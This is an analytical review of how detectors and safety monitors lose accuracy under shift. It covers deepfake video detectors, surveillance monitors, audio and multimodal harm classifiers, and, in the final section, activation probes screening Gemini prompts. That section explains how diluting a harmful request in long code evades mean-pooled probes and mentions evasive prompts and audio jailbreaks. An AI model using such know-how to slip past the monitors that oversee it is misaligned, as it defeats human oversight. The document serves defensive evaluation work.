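FaceForensics++ is still a standard training set, though people can now generate whole scenes from a sentence. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built *DF26* to measure how this change affects detectors. Collections of fakes from social media, such as Deepfake-Eval-2024, are more varied, but often lack a record of which generator made each clip.

DF26 contains 271 real clips of one person speaking, either to the camera, at an official event or in a studio interview. For each clip, a language model wrote a detailed description from four frames, and the researchers gave that description to seven generators. Three open models, Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and LTX 2.3, each made one version from the text alone and another from the text and the real clip's first frame. Four commercial models, Grok Imagine 1.0, Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, worked from text only and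 were not used for the official-event clips because of platform restrictions. This produced 2,420 fakes. Every clip is silent, lasts five seconds and has the same resolution and codec.

The table compares the AUC of nine released detectors on DF26 and on CelebDF++, a recent collection of face swaps and animated faces. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++.

| Detector | CelebDF++ | DF26 | Easiest generator in DF26 | Hardest generator in DF26 |
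|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 0.943 | 0.498 | HunyuanVideo, text: 0.765 | Grok: 0.205 |
| PwTF-DVD | 0.923 | 0.631 | Wan 2.2, text: 0.929 | Veo: 0.267 |
| GenD-PE | 0.899 | 0.697 | Wan 2.6: 0.883 | Wan 2.2, text: 0.586 |
| GenD-CLIP | 0.852 | 0.542 | HunyuanVideo, text: 0.739 | Wan 2.2, text: 0.355 |
| GenD-DINO | 0.826 | 0.547 | Wan 2.6: 0.766 | Wan 2.2, text: 0.347 |
| DFD-HR | 0.816 | 0.635 | HunyuanVideo, text: 0.845 | Grok: 0.439 |
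| FSFM | 0.796 | 0.526 | HunyuanVideo, text: 0.754 | Grok: 0.363 |
| Effort | 0.787 | 0.440 | HunyuanVideo, text: 0.688 | Grok: 0.136 |
| ForAda | 0.756 | 0.566 | HunyuanVideo, text: 0.780 | Grok: 0.389 |

Of the nine detectors, DFD-FCG and PwTF-DVD analyse motion, while the others score single frames. DFD-FCG was the best on CelebDF++ but performed at chance on DF26. CelebDF++ was also new to these detectors, so they could detect fakes in unfamiliar videos as long as the fakes were still altered faces.

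The averages don't show how widely results vary between generators. PwTF-DVD had an AUC of 0.929 on Wan 2.2's text-to-video clips but 0.567 on HunyuanVideo's, even though six other detectors did best on HunyuanVideo's clips. All three GenD detectors did worst on the same Wan 2.2 clips. How hard a generator's clips are to detect depends on which traces the detector uses.

Some of the AUCs are far below 0.5. Effort gave Grok's fakes a lower score than real clips in 86% of comparisons, so it was picking up a difference between them but scoring it in the wrong direction. Reversing its scores would fix this for Grok but make Effort worse than chance on HunyuanVideo's text-to-video clips.

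Both motion-based detectors did worse on videos from commercial generators than on videos from open ones. PwTF-DVD had an AUC of 0.483 on commercial generators and 0.705 on open ones. It also did best on official statements, but none of the fakes in that setting came from commercial generators, so the effect of the setting is hard to separate from the effect of the generator.

People are no better at spotting these fakes. In one test, about 118 student volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. They caught only 25.2% of the fakes that LTX made from a real first frame, about the same as the 24.0% of real clips they wrongly called fake. Three detectors had AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84 on those LTX clips. A developer therefore can't tell by watching fakes which ones a detector will miss.

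### Does newer training data help?

Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE, the detector with the best overall score, to find out whether old training data had caused the failure. They trained it only on official statements, with fakes that one open generator had made from real first frames, and then tested it on the other two settings. They did this separately for each of three generators.

| Training data | Mean AUC | Grok | Kling | Veo | Wan 2.6 |
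|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.760 | 0.665 | 0.710 | 0.766 | 0.883 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.823 | 0.968 | 0.699 | 0.956 | 0.931 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.766 | 0.885 | 0.506 | 0.805 | 0.878 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.723 | 0.747 | 0.655 | 0.730 | 0.743 |

Training on HunyuanVideo raised the mean across all seven generators by 6.3 points, and the mean across the other six by slightly more, about 6.5 points. Training on Wan 2.2 left the seven-generator mean almost unchanged, and training on LTX lowered it. A developer who had tried only LTX might have concluded that training on newer data makes detection worse. None of the three choices improved detection of Kling.

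Training on clips from a generator did not always help the detector with new clips from the same generator. On new LTX clips made from a first frame, its AUC was 0.865 after training on FaceForensics++ but 0.785 after training on LTX clips of that kind. On LTX clips made from text alone, it rose from 0.798 to 0.940.

The experiment changed the size and variety of the training data as well as its age. There were only 71 real official statements to train on, many showing the same speakers, while FaceForensics++ has thousands of videos. A larger collection from LTX might have helped. Still, the HunyuanVideo result supports the researchers' view that old training data caused much of the original failure, because training on so few modern clips raised AUC above 0.93 on three commercial generators.

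It's hard to predict which generator will produce the most useful training data. *Preserving Forgery Artifacts* reports that detectors improve when their training fakes come from better generators. But HunyuanVideo 1.5, which had the lowest rating of the seven DF26 generators on a public leaderboard of text-to-video quality, was the best of the three used for training. Recommending "newer data" is therefore too vague. A developer has to try several generators and test the detector on clips from others that weren't used in training.

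### Fabricated footage of crises

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) reports a wider test, based on 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other events of public importance. The researchers gave nine generators the first frame and a description of each clip, and the generators produced 16,056 fake continuations. This imitates someone who uses a real photograph of a disaster to fake a video of what happened next. All the clips use the same codec, but the fake ones keep their generator's resolution and frame rate.

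Seven conventional detectors had AUCs between 0.676 and 0.986 on older public tests, but averaged between 0.439 and 0.573 on the nine generators. When each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of the matching real clips, the detectors caught on average 6.0% to 7.5% of the fakes from each open generator and 2.8% to 6.4% from each commercial one. Flagging 5% of clips at random would have caught 5% of the fakes. The best single result was 25.2%, by ForgeLens on a fast version of Wan 2.2. These thresholds were tuned to the benchmark's own real clips, which an operator would not have in advance.

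Skyra's apparent success at detecting generated video depended on a shortcut, the length of the clip. Skyra is a multimodal language model that other researchers had trained further for this task, and its prompt includes the time of each frame. One version caught 96.4% of the clips Wan 2.2 made when they all lasted about five seconds, but only 33.8% when their lengths varied, although the first frames and descriptions were the same.

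Liang and colleagues then gave Skyra the same images with frame numbers instead of timestamps. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real and on fake clips, fell from 68.5% to 54.4%. In the dataset released with Skyra, a final timestamp of exactly five seconds was correlated with the label, so the model had probably learned to use the timestamps. An operator whose users upload fakes of other lengths would lose much of the detection rate measured on the benchmark.

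The researchers also simulated how people repost videos by applying four kinds of processing to 150 real clips and the matching fakes, without using real platforms. The clips went through two codecs in turn, and some versions also were cut to half the width and height, ran at 8 frames per second, or had a small news badge in the corner.

| Processing | Conventional detectors, mean AUC | Fakes caught at 5% false positives | Fakes caught by fine-tuned language models |
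|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 5.7% | 46.0% |
| Two codecs | 0.485 | 4.5% | 29.9% |
| Two codecs, half size | 0.464 | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Two codecs, 8 frames per second | 0.497 | 4.0% | 19.8% |
| Two codecs, news badge | 0.491 | 3.8% | 14.0% |
| All four | 0.473 | 2.8% | 1.4% |

The last column averages four set-ups of Skyra and one of another model, BusterX++. With all four changes, these five set-ups labelled nearly every video as real. The badge cut their detection rate by more than half without altering the scene, possibly because they associate such badges with genuine news.

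The conventional detectors already had low accuracy on the original clips, but reposting changed their ranking. ForgeLens, the best on the originals, fell from 0.616 to 0.356, while D3 rose from 0.493 to 0.541. Testing on the original clips would therefore have been a poor way to choose a detector for reposted ones.

### Unfamiliar real videos

A change of camera can make a detector mistake real videos for generated ones. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) found that some detectors flag real videos far more often when the camera keeps refocusing, distorts fast motion or produces sensor noise. These effects disturb the small frame-to-frame changes that the detectors use, so the footage resembles generated video.

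Storing a video differently can have the same effect. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) set detectors' thresholds to flag 5% of real clips from their own benchmark, then tested them on six public collections of real video. Every detector flagged at least 15% of the clips in at least one collection. The highest rates were for MSR-VTT, whose clips originally ran at 25 to 30 frames per second but are stored at 3 in one popular benchmark. One of the detectors, ReStraV, reads 24 frames from each clip, and at 3 frames per second most of those frames are repeats.

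### Moving a monitor to another camera

A surveillance monitor faces a change of camera whenever an operator installs it at a new site. Many surveillance monitors, like those that detect machine faults from sound, are trained only on normal examples. Rashidi (2026) built simple monitors of this kind in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*. Each uses a pretrained image model to turn a frame into a vector, then measures that vector's distance from the vectors of the most similar normal frames in its training data.

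Rashidi used footage from two walkways (Ped1 and Ped2), a campus avenue and ShanghaiTech, a dataset that covers many campus scenes. Across four image models, the average AUC was 0.704 on the dataset that supplied the normal frames and 0.499 on the others. The results for DINOv2, the model with the highest average on familiar footage, were:

| Tested on | Normal frames from Ped1 | From Ped2 | From Avenue | From ShanghaiTech |
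|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ped1 | 0.688 | 0.484 | 0.462 | 0.540 |
| Ped2 | 0.564 | 0.901 | 0.570 | 0.714 |
| Avenue | 0.436 | 0.391 | 0.625 | 0.486 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.498 | 0.686 |

A frame from a new site is far from all the familiar frames because its background is different, even when nothing unusual is happening. Replacing the distance measure with a different statistical model gave almost the same loss. Monitors built on ShanghaiTech transferred somewhat better than monitors built elsewhere and tested on it, perhaps because the ShanghaiTech monitors had learned from more than one scene. The sites also differ in what counts as abnormal, from bicycles on a walkway to people running, so part of the loss may come from the labels.

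These monitors were unusable even on familiar footage, where they raised a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour to catch 90% of abnormal frames. On other footage, the median was 32,456. An hour has 36,000 frames at 10 frames per second, so the monitors flagged about 90% of normal frames on the unfamiliar footage, as random flagging would. The fall in AUC is a more useful result than these counts, which are weak evidence about commercial products because a real system would merge alarms from neighbouring frames and better detectors exist.

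Monitors trained on examples of the harm also lose accuracy. Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, trained small networks to detect violence in three datasets. SCVD has footage in the style of city security cameras, RWF-2000 has fights in surveillance-like clips, and Real-Life Violence Situations mixes many sources. The table gives accuracy for one of their networks, with AUC in brackets.

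| Training data | SCVD | RWF-2000 | Real-Life Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCVD | 99.4% (1.000) | 63.6% (0.711) | 62.7% (0.843) |
| RWF-2000 | 67.9% (0.739) | 82.8% (0.890) | 69.7% (0.875) |
| Real-Life Violence | 63.2% (0.647) | 60.9% (0.707) | 96.7% (0.995) |
| The two other datasets | 73.8% (0.780) | 66.7% (0.766) | 78.0% (0.874) |
| All three | 99.4% (1.000) | 82.8% (0.901) | 97.7% (0.997) |

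Part of the drop in accuracy looks like a threshold shift. The network trained on RWF-2000 had nearly the same AUC on Real-Life Violence as on its own dataset, but its accuracy was 13 points lower. A new threshold would probably recover some of that. It would help much less for the network trained on Real-Life Violence and tested on SCVD, where the AUC was only 0.647.

Training on two datasets instead of one always improved accuracy on the third, but accuracy was still 16 to 26 points lower than when the third was included in training. Even the network trained on all three datasets was right only 82.8% of the time on RWF-2000, the same as the network trained on RWF-2000 alone.

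## Does a monitor trained on one medium work on another?

A company that has a good text monitor may want to check voice messages and videos too, without collecting thousands of labelled examples of each. It can convert them to text and run the monitor on that. Or it can start from a model that takes in text, images, video and audio directly, and train it to recognise harm.

| Design | Information lost | What can shift |
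|---|---|---|
| Convert everything to text | Tone, the speaker's age and identity, sounds other than speech, most of the picture | Transcription errors, which depend on language, accent and noise |
| One model for all media | Frames and fine detail that the model skips to save computation | Which media arrive together, which of them carries the harm, whether one is missing |

Some content is harmful only in combination with content in another medium. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, give the example of the text "I want to fly" beside a picture of a person on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest suicide. A text monitor could catch this only if it also received a description of the picture that mentioned the rooftop.

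### What a transcript leaves out

Video moderation systems commonly check sampled frames and a transcript of the speech. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from TikTok, describes two kinds of error that result. The system misses violations when the evidence is in the sound but not in the words. It also removes harmless clips when the transcript contains risky words whose innocent meaning is clear from the original sound and picture. *Beyond Content* (2026) gives moaning as an example of sexual content that gets past text-based detection.

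More training on transcripts can't fix this. If t(x) is the transcript of a recording x, a text monitor computes

score = f( t(x) )

Two recordings with the same transcript therefore get the same score, whatever f is. Suppose a dating service wants an alarm whenever a child is speaking, and 50 adults and 50 children each say "Hi, how was your day?" The monitor has to flag all 100 recordings or none, so it gets 50 wrong. A better speech recogniser doesn't help, because it is meant to produce the same words whoever says them. A scream has no words, so its transcript is empty or wrong.

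The words that remain in a transcript may also differ from the written text that a text monitor was trained on, because transcripts contain recognition errors and often lack punctuation.

### A sound detector beside a text monitor

Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, kept the transcript but added SoundGuard, a detector that works on the waveform. It checks for children's voices, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire and screams of distress. In parallel, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the recording, and a small language model called TextGuard scores the transcript for 15 kinds of harm, including fraud and self-harm.

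Simple rules combine the scores. If s is a SoundGuard score and c a TextGuard score, one rule might be

block if s(child's voice) ≥ τ₁ and c(sexual content) ≥ τ₂

An operator can change AudioGuard's rules without retraining either part, but its accuracy depends heavily on the thresholds. Its average accuracy on the researchers' benchmark was 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5, 35.8% at 0.1, and 40.4% at 0.9.

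To prepare TextGuard for transcription errors, the researchers had a speech synthesizer read training texts aloud and a speech recognizer transcribe them. This raised its accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6% on one set of spoken test items and from 93.2% to 95.9% on another, removing more than a third of the errors in each. Synthetic speech is usually clear, however, so a recognizer probably makes different mistakes on a mumbled call from a moving car.

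The benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, has 13,535 items in English, with categories drawn from the published policies of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord. The researchers collected sound effects from public sources, and used voice cloning and speech synthesis to control who says what. They included many harmless items that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, such as sirens in films and sensitive words in lessons. They kept a harmful item only if ordinary transcript-based moderation did not flag it and human reviewers agreed that it broke the rules. AudioSafetyBench is therefore good for finding harm that transcripts miss, but not for estimating how often they miss it in ordinary traffic.

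The table gives accuracy on the voice or sound alone, ignoring the words. The last column covers speech from a test of the commercial voice generator ElevenLabs.

| Monitor | Speech | Other sounds | ElevenLabs speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundGuard | 83.2% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7% | 57.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9% | 45.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5% | 32.0% | 36.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.5% | 23.0% | 10.3% |
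| Gemma 3n | 19.4% | 36.2% | 42.7% |

Gemini 3, by contrast, judged the content of the speech items correctly 93.4% of the time, almost the same as TextGuard's 93.6%. Its mistakes were usually in judging the voice.

The comparison favours SoundGuard, which was trained on the benchmark's own categories. The general models had to name the celebrity in a fixed format, and their prompt didn't list sounds such as gunfire among the possible answers. Some of the published figures also conflict. AudioGuard is reported to get both sound and content right on 89.0% of the ElevenLabs items, but SoundGuard is reported to get only 79.0% of the same items right, and the two figures can't both be correct. Kang and colleagues also give SoundGuard's accuracy on other sounds as 81.5% in one place and 87.5% in another. The gap on speech is too large for errors of this size to explain, but the exact numbers are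 uncertain.

Because SoundGuard works on the waveform, codecs and microphones may affect it as they affect other audio monitors. The researchers tested only the effect of added background noise, which lowered AudioGuard's accuracy on speech from 83.2% to 79.3%.

### From English to sixteen other languages

One clear advantage of converting speech to text is that a text monitor can build on a language model that already knows many languages. Kang and colleagues trained TextGuard on English only, then tested it on 1,350 items translated into each of 16 other languages.

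| Language | F1 before safety training | F1 after training in English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.657 | 0.862 |
| French | 0.547 | 0.692 |
| Spanish | 0.523 | 0.689 |
| Chinese | 0.462 | 0.621 |
| Arabic | 0.431 | 0.584 |
| Hindi | 0.415 | 0.562 |
| Average of the 16 other languages | 0.473 | 0.620 |

F1 rose in every language. The average gain outside English was 0.147, or 72% of the gain in English, although TextGuard's training data had no labelled examples in those languages. This is strong evidence that a monitor doesn't always need training data in the language it will screen. The likely explanation, as with the toxic-speech classifier MuTox, is that the underlying model represents sentences with the same meaning similarly in every language.

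The improvement transferred to the other languages better than the accuracy did. English's lead over them grew from 0.18 to 0.24. A monitor that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.667 if half the translated items are harmful, as in the English set, and F1 measures only the choice between harmful and harmless. TextGuard beat that score in only three of the 16 languages.

The test is also easier than real use because it covers only harms that someone first thought of in English. Google Translate produced the foreign versions and a synthesizer spoke them, so they don't include the slang, code words or local scams that a monitor in Delhi or Cairo would have to recognise.

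### Leaving one medium out of safety training

OmniGuard tests the other design. It builds on Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba that accepts text, images, video and audio. Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained it on more than 210,000 examples covering all four media, each with a label and a written explanation of why the content is safe or unsafe. In a separate experiment, they left out each medium in turn, trained on the other three, and tested on all four.

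| Medium | F1 when included in safety training | F1 when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| Images | 78.3% | 76.8% |
| Video | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| Audio | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Average of all four | 77.5% | 75.8% |

The published averages are 81.8% and 79.4%, but they omit audio. With or without audio, leaving out a medium lowered the average by only about two points. The text row may have F1 and accuracy swapped, since the finished model's main results give an F1 of 77.2% and an accuracy of 88.0%. Even if they are swapped, both measures fell by about three points when text was left out.

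Without any safety training, the 7-billion-parameter base model had an average F1 of 56.3% on images. A model with no image training scored 76.8%, so most of the improvement on images seems to have come from examples in other media. The comparison is rough, because the finished OmniGuard scored lower in the main results, at 74.9%, which suggests that the 76.8% and 74.9% averages don't cover the same tests.

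In this experiment, only the safety training left out a medium. The base model had already learned to interpret all four, so it could connect a picture of a knife attack with a written description of one. The result doesn't apply to media that the base model can't interpret, or to detectors of fakes, which look for traces of how a file was made rather than for its meaning. The fake-speech detector in *AUDDT*, for example, performed at chance on generated sound effects.

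### Prompts read aloud

The audio row is also less informative than it looks, because one of OmniGuard's two audio tests consists of written prompts read aloud by a speech synthesizer. These are the 1,756 test prompts of WildGuardMix, a collection of requests to chatbots. A model with no audio in its safety training would still have learned from up to 86,759 written examples from the same collection. To do well, it only had to understand clear speech and apply what it had learned from text. Consistent with this, leaving text out of the training made the model worse on the spoken prompts.

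The other audio test uses English recordings from MuTox. OmniGuard-7B had an F1 of 87.8% on the prompts read aloud and 43.7% on MuTox, even though its training data included 13,617 MuTox clips. Judging by the published scores, harmful clips are rarer in MuTox, which explains part of the difference because a lower base rate reduces F1 even for an equally good monitor. Six of the seven models compared did much worse on MuTox, including GPT-4o, which scored 38.7% there and 81.6% on the prompts read aloud. The seventh, Qwen2-Audio, scored below 28% on both.

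When a synthesizer reads a written prompt aloud, the meaning stays the same, and the audio has no added anger, sarcasm or second speaker. Kang and colleagues object to tests of this kind for the same reason. Their own benchmark varies the voice and adds sound effects, but most of its speech is synthetic too, so it can't show how a monitor handles a real argument in a noisy room.

### Mixed inputs

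Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to more combinations of media in *GuardReasoner-Omni*. They trained monitors on 181,000 examples and tested them on 24 sets of potentially harmful requests. Nine sets contain only text, three only images, three only video and two only audio. The remaining seven pair text with an image, a video or an audio recording.

The larger of the two models had an average F1 of 82.0% on text, 92.4% on images, 81.2% on video and 86.0% on audio. The averages give more weight to larger test sets. The best specialised monitor scored 84.3% on text, so covering every medium lowered performance on text only slightly.

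The audio average, like OmniGuard's, combines very different scores. The model scored 100% on a spoken version of AdvBench and 99.95% on a set of audio jailbreaks, but only 45.4% on MuTox. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a monitor that flagged everything would also score 100%. Qwen3-Omni, a general model without this safety training, scored 99.8% on both the spoken AdvBench and the audio jailbreaks.

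The new training made a much bigger difference on surveillance footage. On UCF-Crime, a collection of security-camera videos, Qwen3-Omni had an F1 of 0%, while GuardReasoner-Omni, whose training data included other videos from that collection, had 89.9%. General skill with video was not enough for this task, at least with the prompt the researchers used.

None of the tests combines more than two media, and Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation. A monitor that compares only two media at a time might miss the threat in a video of someone's front door with a voice reading out the address and a caption that says "pay him a visit". The researchers also note that policies differ between platforms and cultures, which would change the correct label in borderline cases.

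Even a model that accepts video directly doesn't process all of it. During training, GuardReasoner-Omni received one frame per second, up to 128 frames per video, with at most 50,176 pixels (224 × 224) per frame. At that rate, a weapon visible for half a second may not appear in any sampled frame.

### A model that accepts sound may not use it

Ye and colleagues found that training their model to follow instructions about sound and video raised its score on an audio reasoning test from 34.2 to 71.0, but also raised its average error rate in transcribing speech across many languages from 29.3% to 34.9%. They suggest that the model can often get the right answer from the picture or other context, so the training does little to make it keep using the details of the audio.

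*MOZAIC* (2026) found a similar problem in general models asked to detect fakes. Removing the sound changed five models' accuracy at sorting clips into four classes by at most 3.5 points, and three of the models improved. Qwen3-Omni's balanced accuracy at judging whether the sound was fake was 58.6% when it had only the sound and 51.8% when it also had the picture. An operator who buys a monitor that accepts audio should therefore test it on clips in which only the audio is harmful or fake.

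### When one channel is silent or fake

Specialised audio-visual detectors combine the two channels in a step called fusion. In the simplest version, v is a vector that describes the picture, a is one that describes the sound, and

score = σ( w_v·v + w_a·a + b )

If every clip arrives without sound, the sound term adds the same amount to each total, so the order of the clips depends only on the picture, and the old threshold is probably wrong. Missing sound can do more damage when the fusion is more complex. The detector in *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (Ahmad, Zhang and Mao, 2026) mixes information from the sound into its description of the picture before it classifies anything, so silence can also change how it analyzes the picture.

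This detector had an AUC of 0.998 on FakeAVCeleb, its home dataset. All the fakes in its training data had an altered picture and genuine sound. The researchers then tested it on three other datasets with fakes from new generators. One of these datasets, DFDM, has no sound, so they used silence as the audio.

| Test clips | Sound of the fakes | AUC | Genuine clips passed | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
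| DeepfakeTIMIT, higher quality | Genuine | 0.573 | 99.1% | 7.2% |
| DeepfakeTIMIT, lower quality | Genuine | 0.725 | 99.1% | 34.1% |
| DFDM, lossless | Silence | 0.496 | 99.2% | 1.3% |
| DFDM, lightly compressed | Silence | 0.496 | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| DFDM, more compressed | Silence | 0.496 | 92.3% | 9.0% |
| LAV-DF, only picture faked | Genuine | 0.516 (all LAV-DF clips) | 63.2% | 42.8% |
| LAV-DF, only sound faked | Fake | as above | as above | 42.2% |
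| LAV-DF, both faked | Fake | as above | as above | 38.6% |

On DFDM, the detector could not tell genuine clips from fakes at any compression level. A small change in compression switched it from passing nearly every clip to flagging nearly every clip. When it flagged nearly every clip, it had a high F1 of 88.8% only because four-fifths of the clips are fake.

Ahmad and colleagues take the DFDM result as confirmation that the fusion fails when clips are silent. They may well be right, but DFDM also differs in its generators, and the detector did almost as badly on LAV-DF, where every clip has sound. Testing the same clips with and without their sound would separate the effect of silence from that of the generators. On lossless DFDM, the detector passed 99.2% of the genuine clips but also 98.7% of the fakes, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that it reliably recognises genuine video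 in new datasets. The high pass rate on DeepfakeTIMIT may be due to the training data, which included 320 genuine clips from that dataset and none of its fakes. A detector trained on such data could learn to classify anything resembling DeepfakeTIMIT as real.

In the LAV-DF rows, the detector, which had never trained on fake sound, caught 42.2% of the clips in which only the sound was fake, but it also flagged 36.8% of the genuine clips. The label "fake" doesn't specify whether the picture or the sound was altered, so a developer can have thousands of audio-visual fakes without a single example of cloned speech.

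Detectors that look for disagreement between sound and picture face another problem, because newer generators produce both together. *Leave No Stone Unturned* (2026) took detectors trained on FakeAVCeleb and tested them on clips from six recent generators, including Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. AVFF, which learns how sound and picture fit together in real videos, had an AUC of 0.991 on FakeAVCeleb and 0.955 on an older set of Korean deepfakes, but 0.653 on the new clips. The paper's own detector, HAVIC, had the highest AUC on the new clips, about 0.76. It is trained with an extra classifier for each channel, so that it can't rely entirely on whichever is easier. Without these classifiers, its AUC on the new clips was about 0.72.

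Sometimes a detector can't match lips to speech even though the video has both picture and sound. *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection via Forgery-aware Audio-Visual Adaptation* (2025) reports that its detector fails when several people talk at once, the speaker's lips hardly move, something covers the mouth or the face is turned to the side. In dubbed films, the lips are visible but don't match the sound, so a detector trained only on undubbed speech could easily flag them even though nobody is trying to deceive the viewer.

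## What happens to language-model monitors when conversations or models change?

A language-model monitor can fail because conversations differ from its training data or because the developer updates the model. Updates mostly affect probes, which read the model's activations and so depend on how that model represents text. A separate classifier that reads only the text doesn't depend on those activations.

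### How a probe combines its scores

A probe scores each token's activations, then pools those scores into a single score for the whole prompt. The choice of pooling rule matters a great deal on long prompts.

Suppose a request for malware contains ten tokens that each score 8, and all other tokens score 0. The monitor averages the scores over the whole prompt and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.5. If the prompt is 100 tokens long, the average is 80/100 = 0.8, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the user pastes the same request into 100,000 tokens of computer code, the average is about 0.0008, and the monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

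| Invented example: pooling rule | Score, 100 tokens | Score, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Attention | 7.5 | 0.12 |
| Highest average of any ten tokens in a row | 8 | 8 |

An attention probe computes a weighted average, and it learns from the training data which activations deserve a high weight. If s_j is the score of token j and a_j is its weight, then

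score = Σ_j a_j·s_j / Σ_j a_j

In the table, each alarming token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. Ten such tokens outweigh 90 ordinary tokens but not 99,990.

The last rule in the table slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt and keeps the highest average, so extra text can raise the score but can't lower it. If each window of harmless text independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high by accident, a harmless prompt causes a false alarm about 0.01% of the time at 100 tokens and about 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens.

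### Google DeepMind's probe for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues faced this problem with their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data included 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short prompts unrelated to security, and only 41 attacks spread over several turns. It also included harmless questions and conversations about security, but no long prompts.

For the tests, the researchers surrounded ordinary coding requests with software from public repositories to make prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They built long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

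The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. When they set the threshold, they counted a false alarm on an unrelated prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The table compares some of their probes with three Gemini models that read the prompt and judged it.

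| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 3.3% |
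| Attention probe, long prompts added to training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| MultiMax probe, highest single tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% | 25.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
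| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% |

The ordinary attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Adding long prompts to its training data cut the miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. This was partly because the activations for so many million-token prompts don't fit in the chips' memory.

Changing the pooling rule worked almost as well. The probe that keeps the highest-scoring ten-token window missed 3.0% of long attacks, although it had never trained on a long prompt, and it flagged no more long harmless prompts than the expensive probe did. A search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, found another design with similar results, which missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts.

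Other pooling rules caught the long attacks only by raising far more false alarms. The two linear probes in the table differ only in how they pool the scores. Using the peak of a moving average instead of the overall average cut missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, but the probe then flagged three-quarters of harmless security conversations. The MultiMax probe, which adds up the highest token scores from 20 scoring rules, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. On short prompts unrelated to security, every monitor in the table had a false positive rate of 0.2% to 1.1%, so a test on those alone would not have revealed the difference.

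The attention probe may have failed partly because its threshold, which was chosen on short prompts, was too high for long ones. This would explain why it flagged none of the long harmless prompts. A lower threshold might have caught more attacks, but Kramár and colleagues don't report an AUC for long prompts, so it's unclear how many.

No monitor was best on every kind of data. The ten-token window greatly improved the probe's detection of long attacks, but with it the probe flagged 11.5% of harmless security conversations, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary attention probe. That difference is uncertain because the published percentages imply that the test had only about 61 such conversations. Attacks over several turns remained difficult to detect even though the training data included 41 examples, perhaps because that was too few. Every monitor also missed some prompts written to evade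 detection.

### Language models as monitors

A general language model can act as a monitor without any training examples of attacks. The operator writes instructions explaining what counts as an attack, adds the user's prompt, and asks the model whether the prompt is an attack. The model relies on those instructions and on what it learned from its much broader training.

This made the two stronger Gemini models less sensitive to length. Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones, and Pro missed 16.0% and 13.4%. Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. A language model's broad training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will cope with long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also tried eight other sets of instructions, but none gave a significant improvement.

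The main drawback of language-model monitors is their cost, because the monitor has to process the whole prompt again. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as language models with similar accuracy.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a language model

In a cascade, a language model judges only the cases where a probe's score falls between two thresholds. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the best cascade with the language model Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges for error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix.

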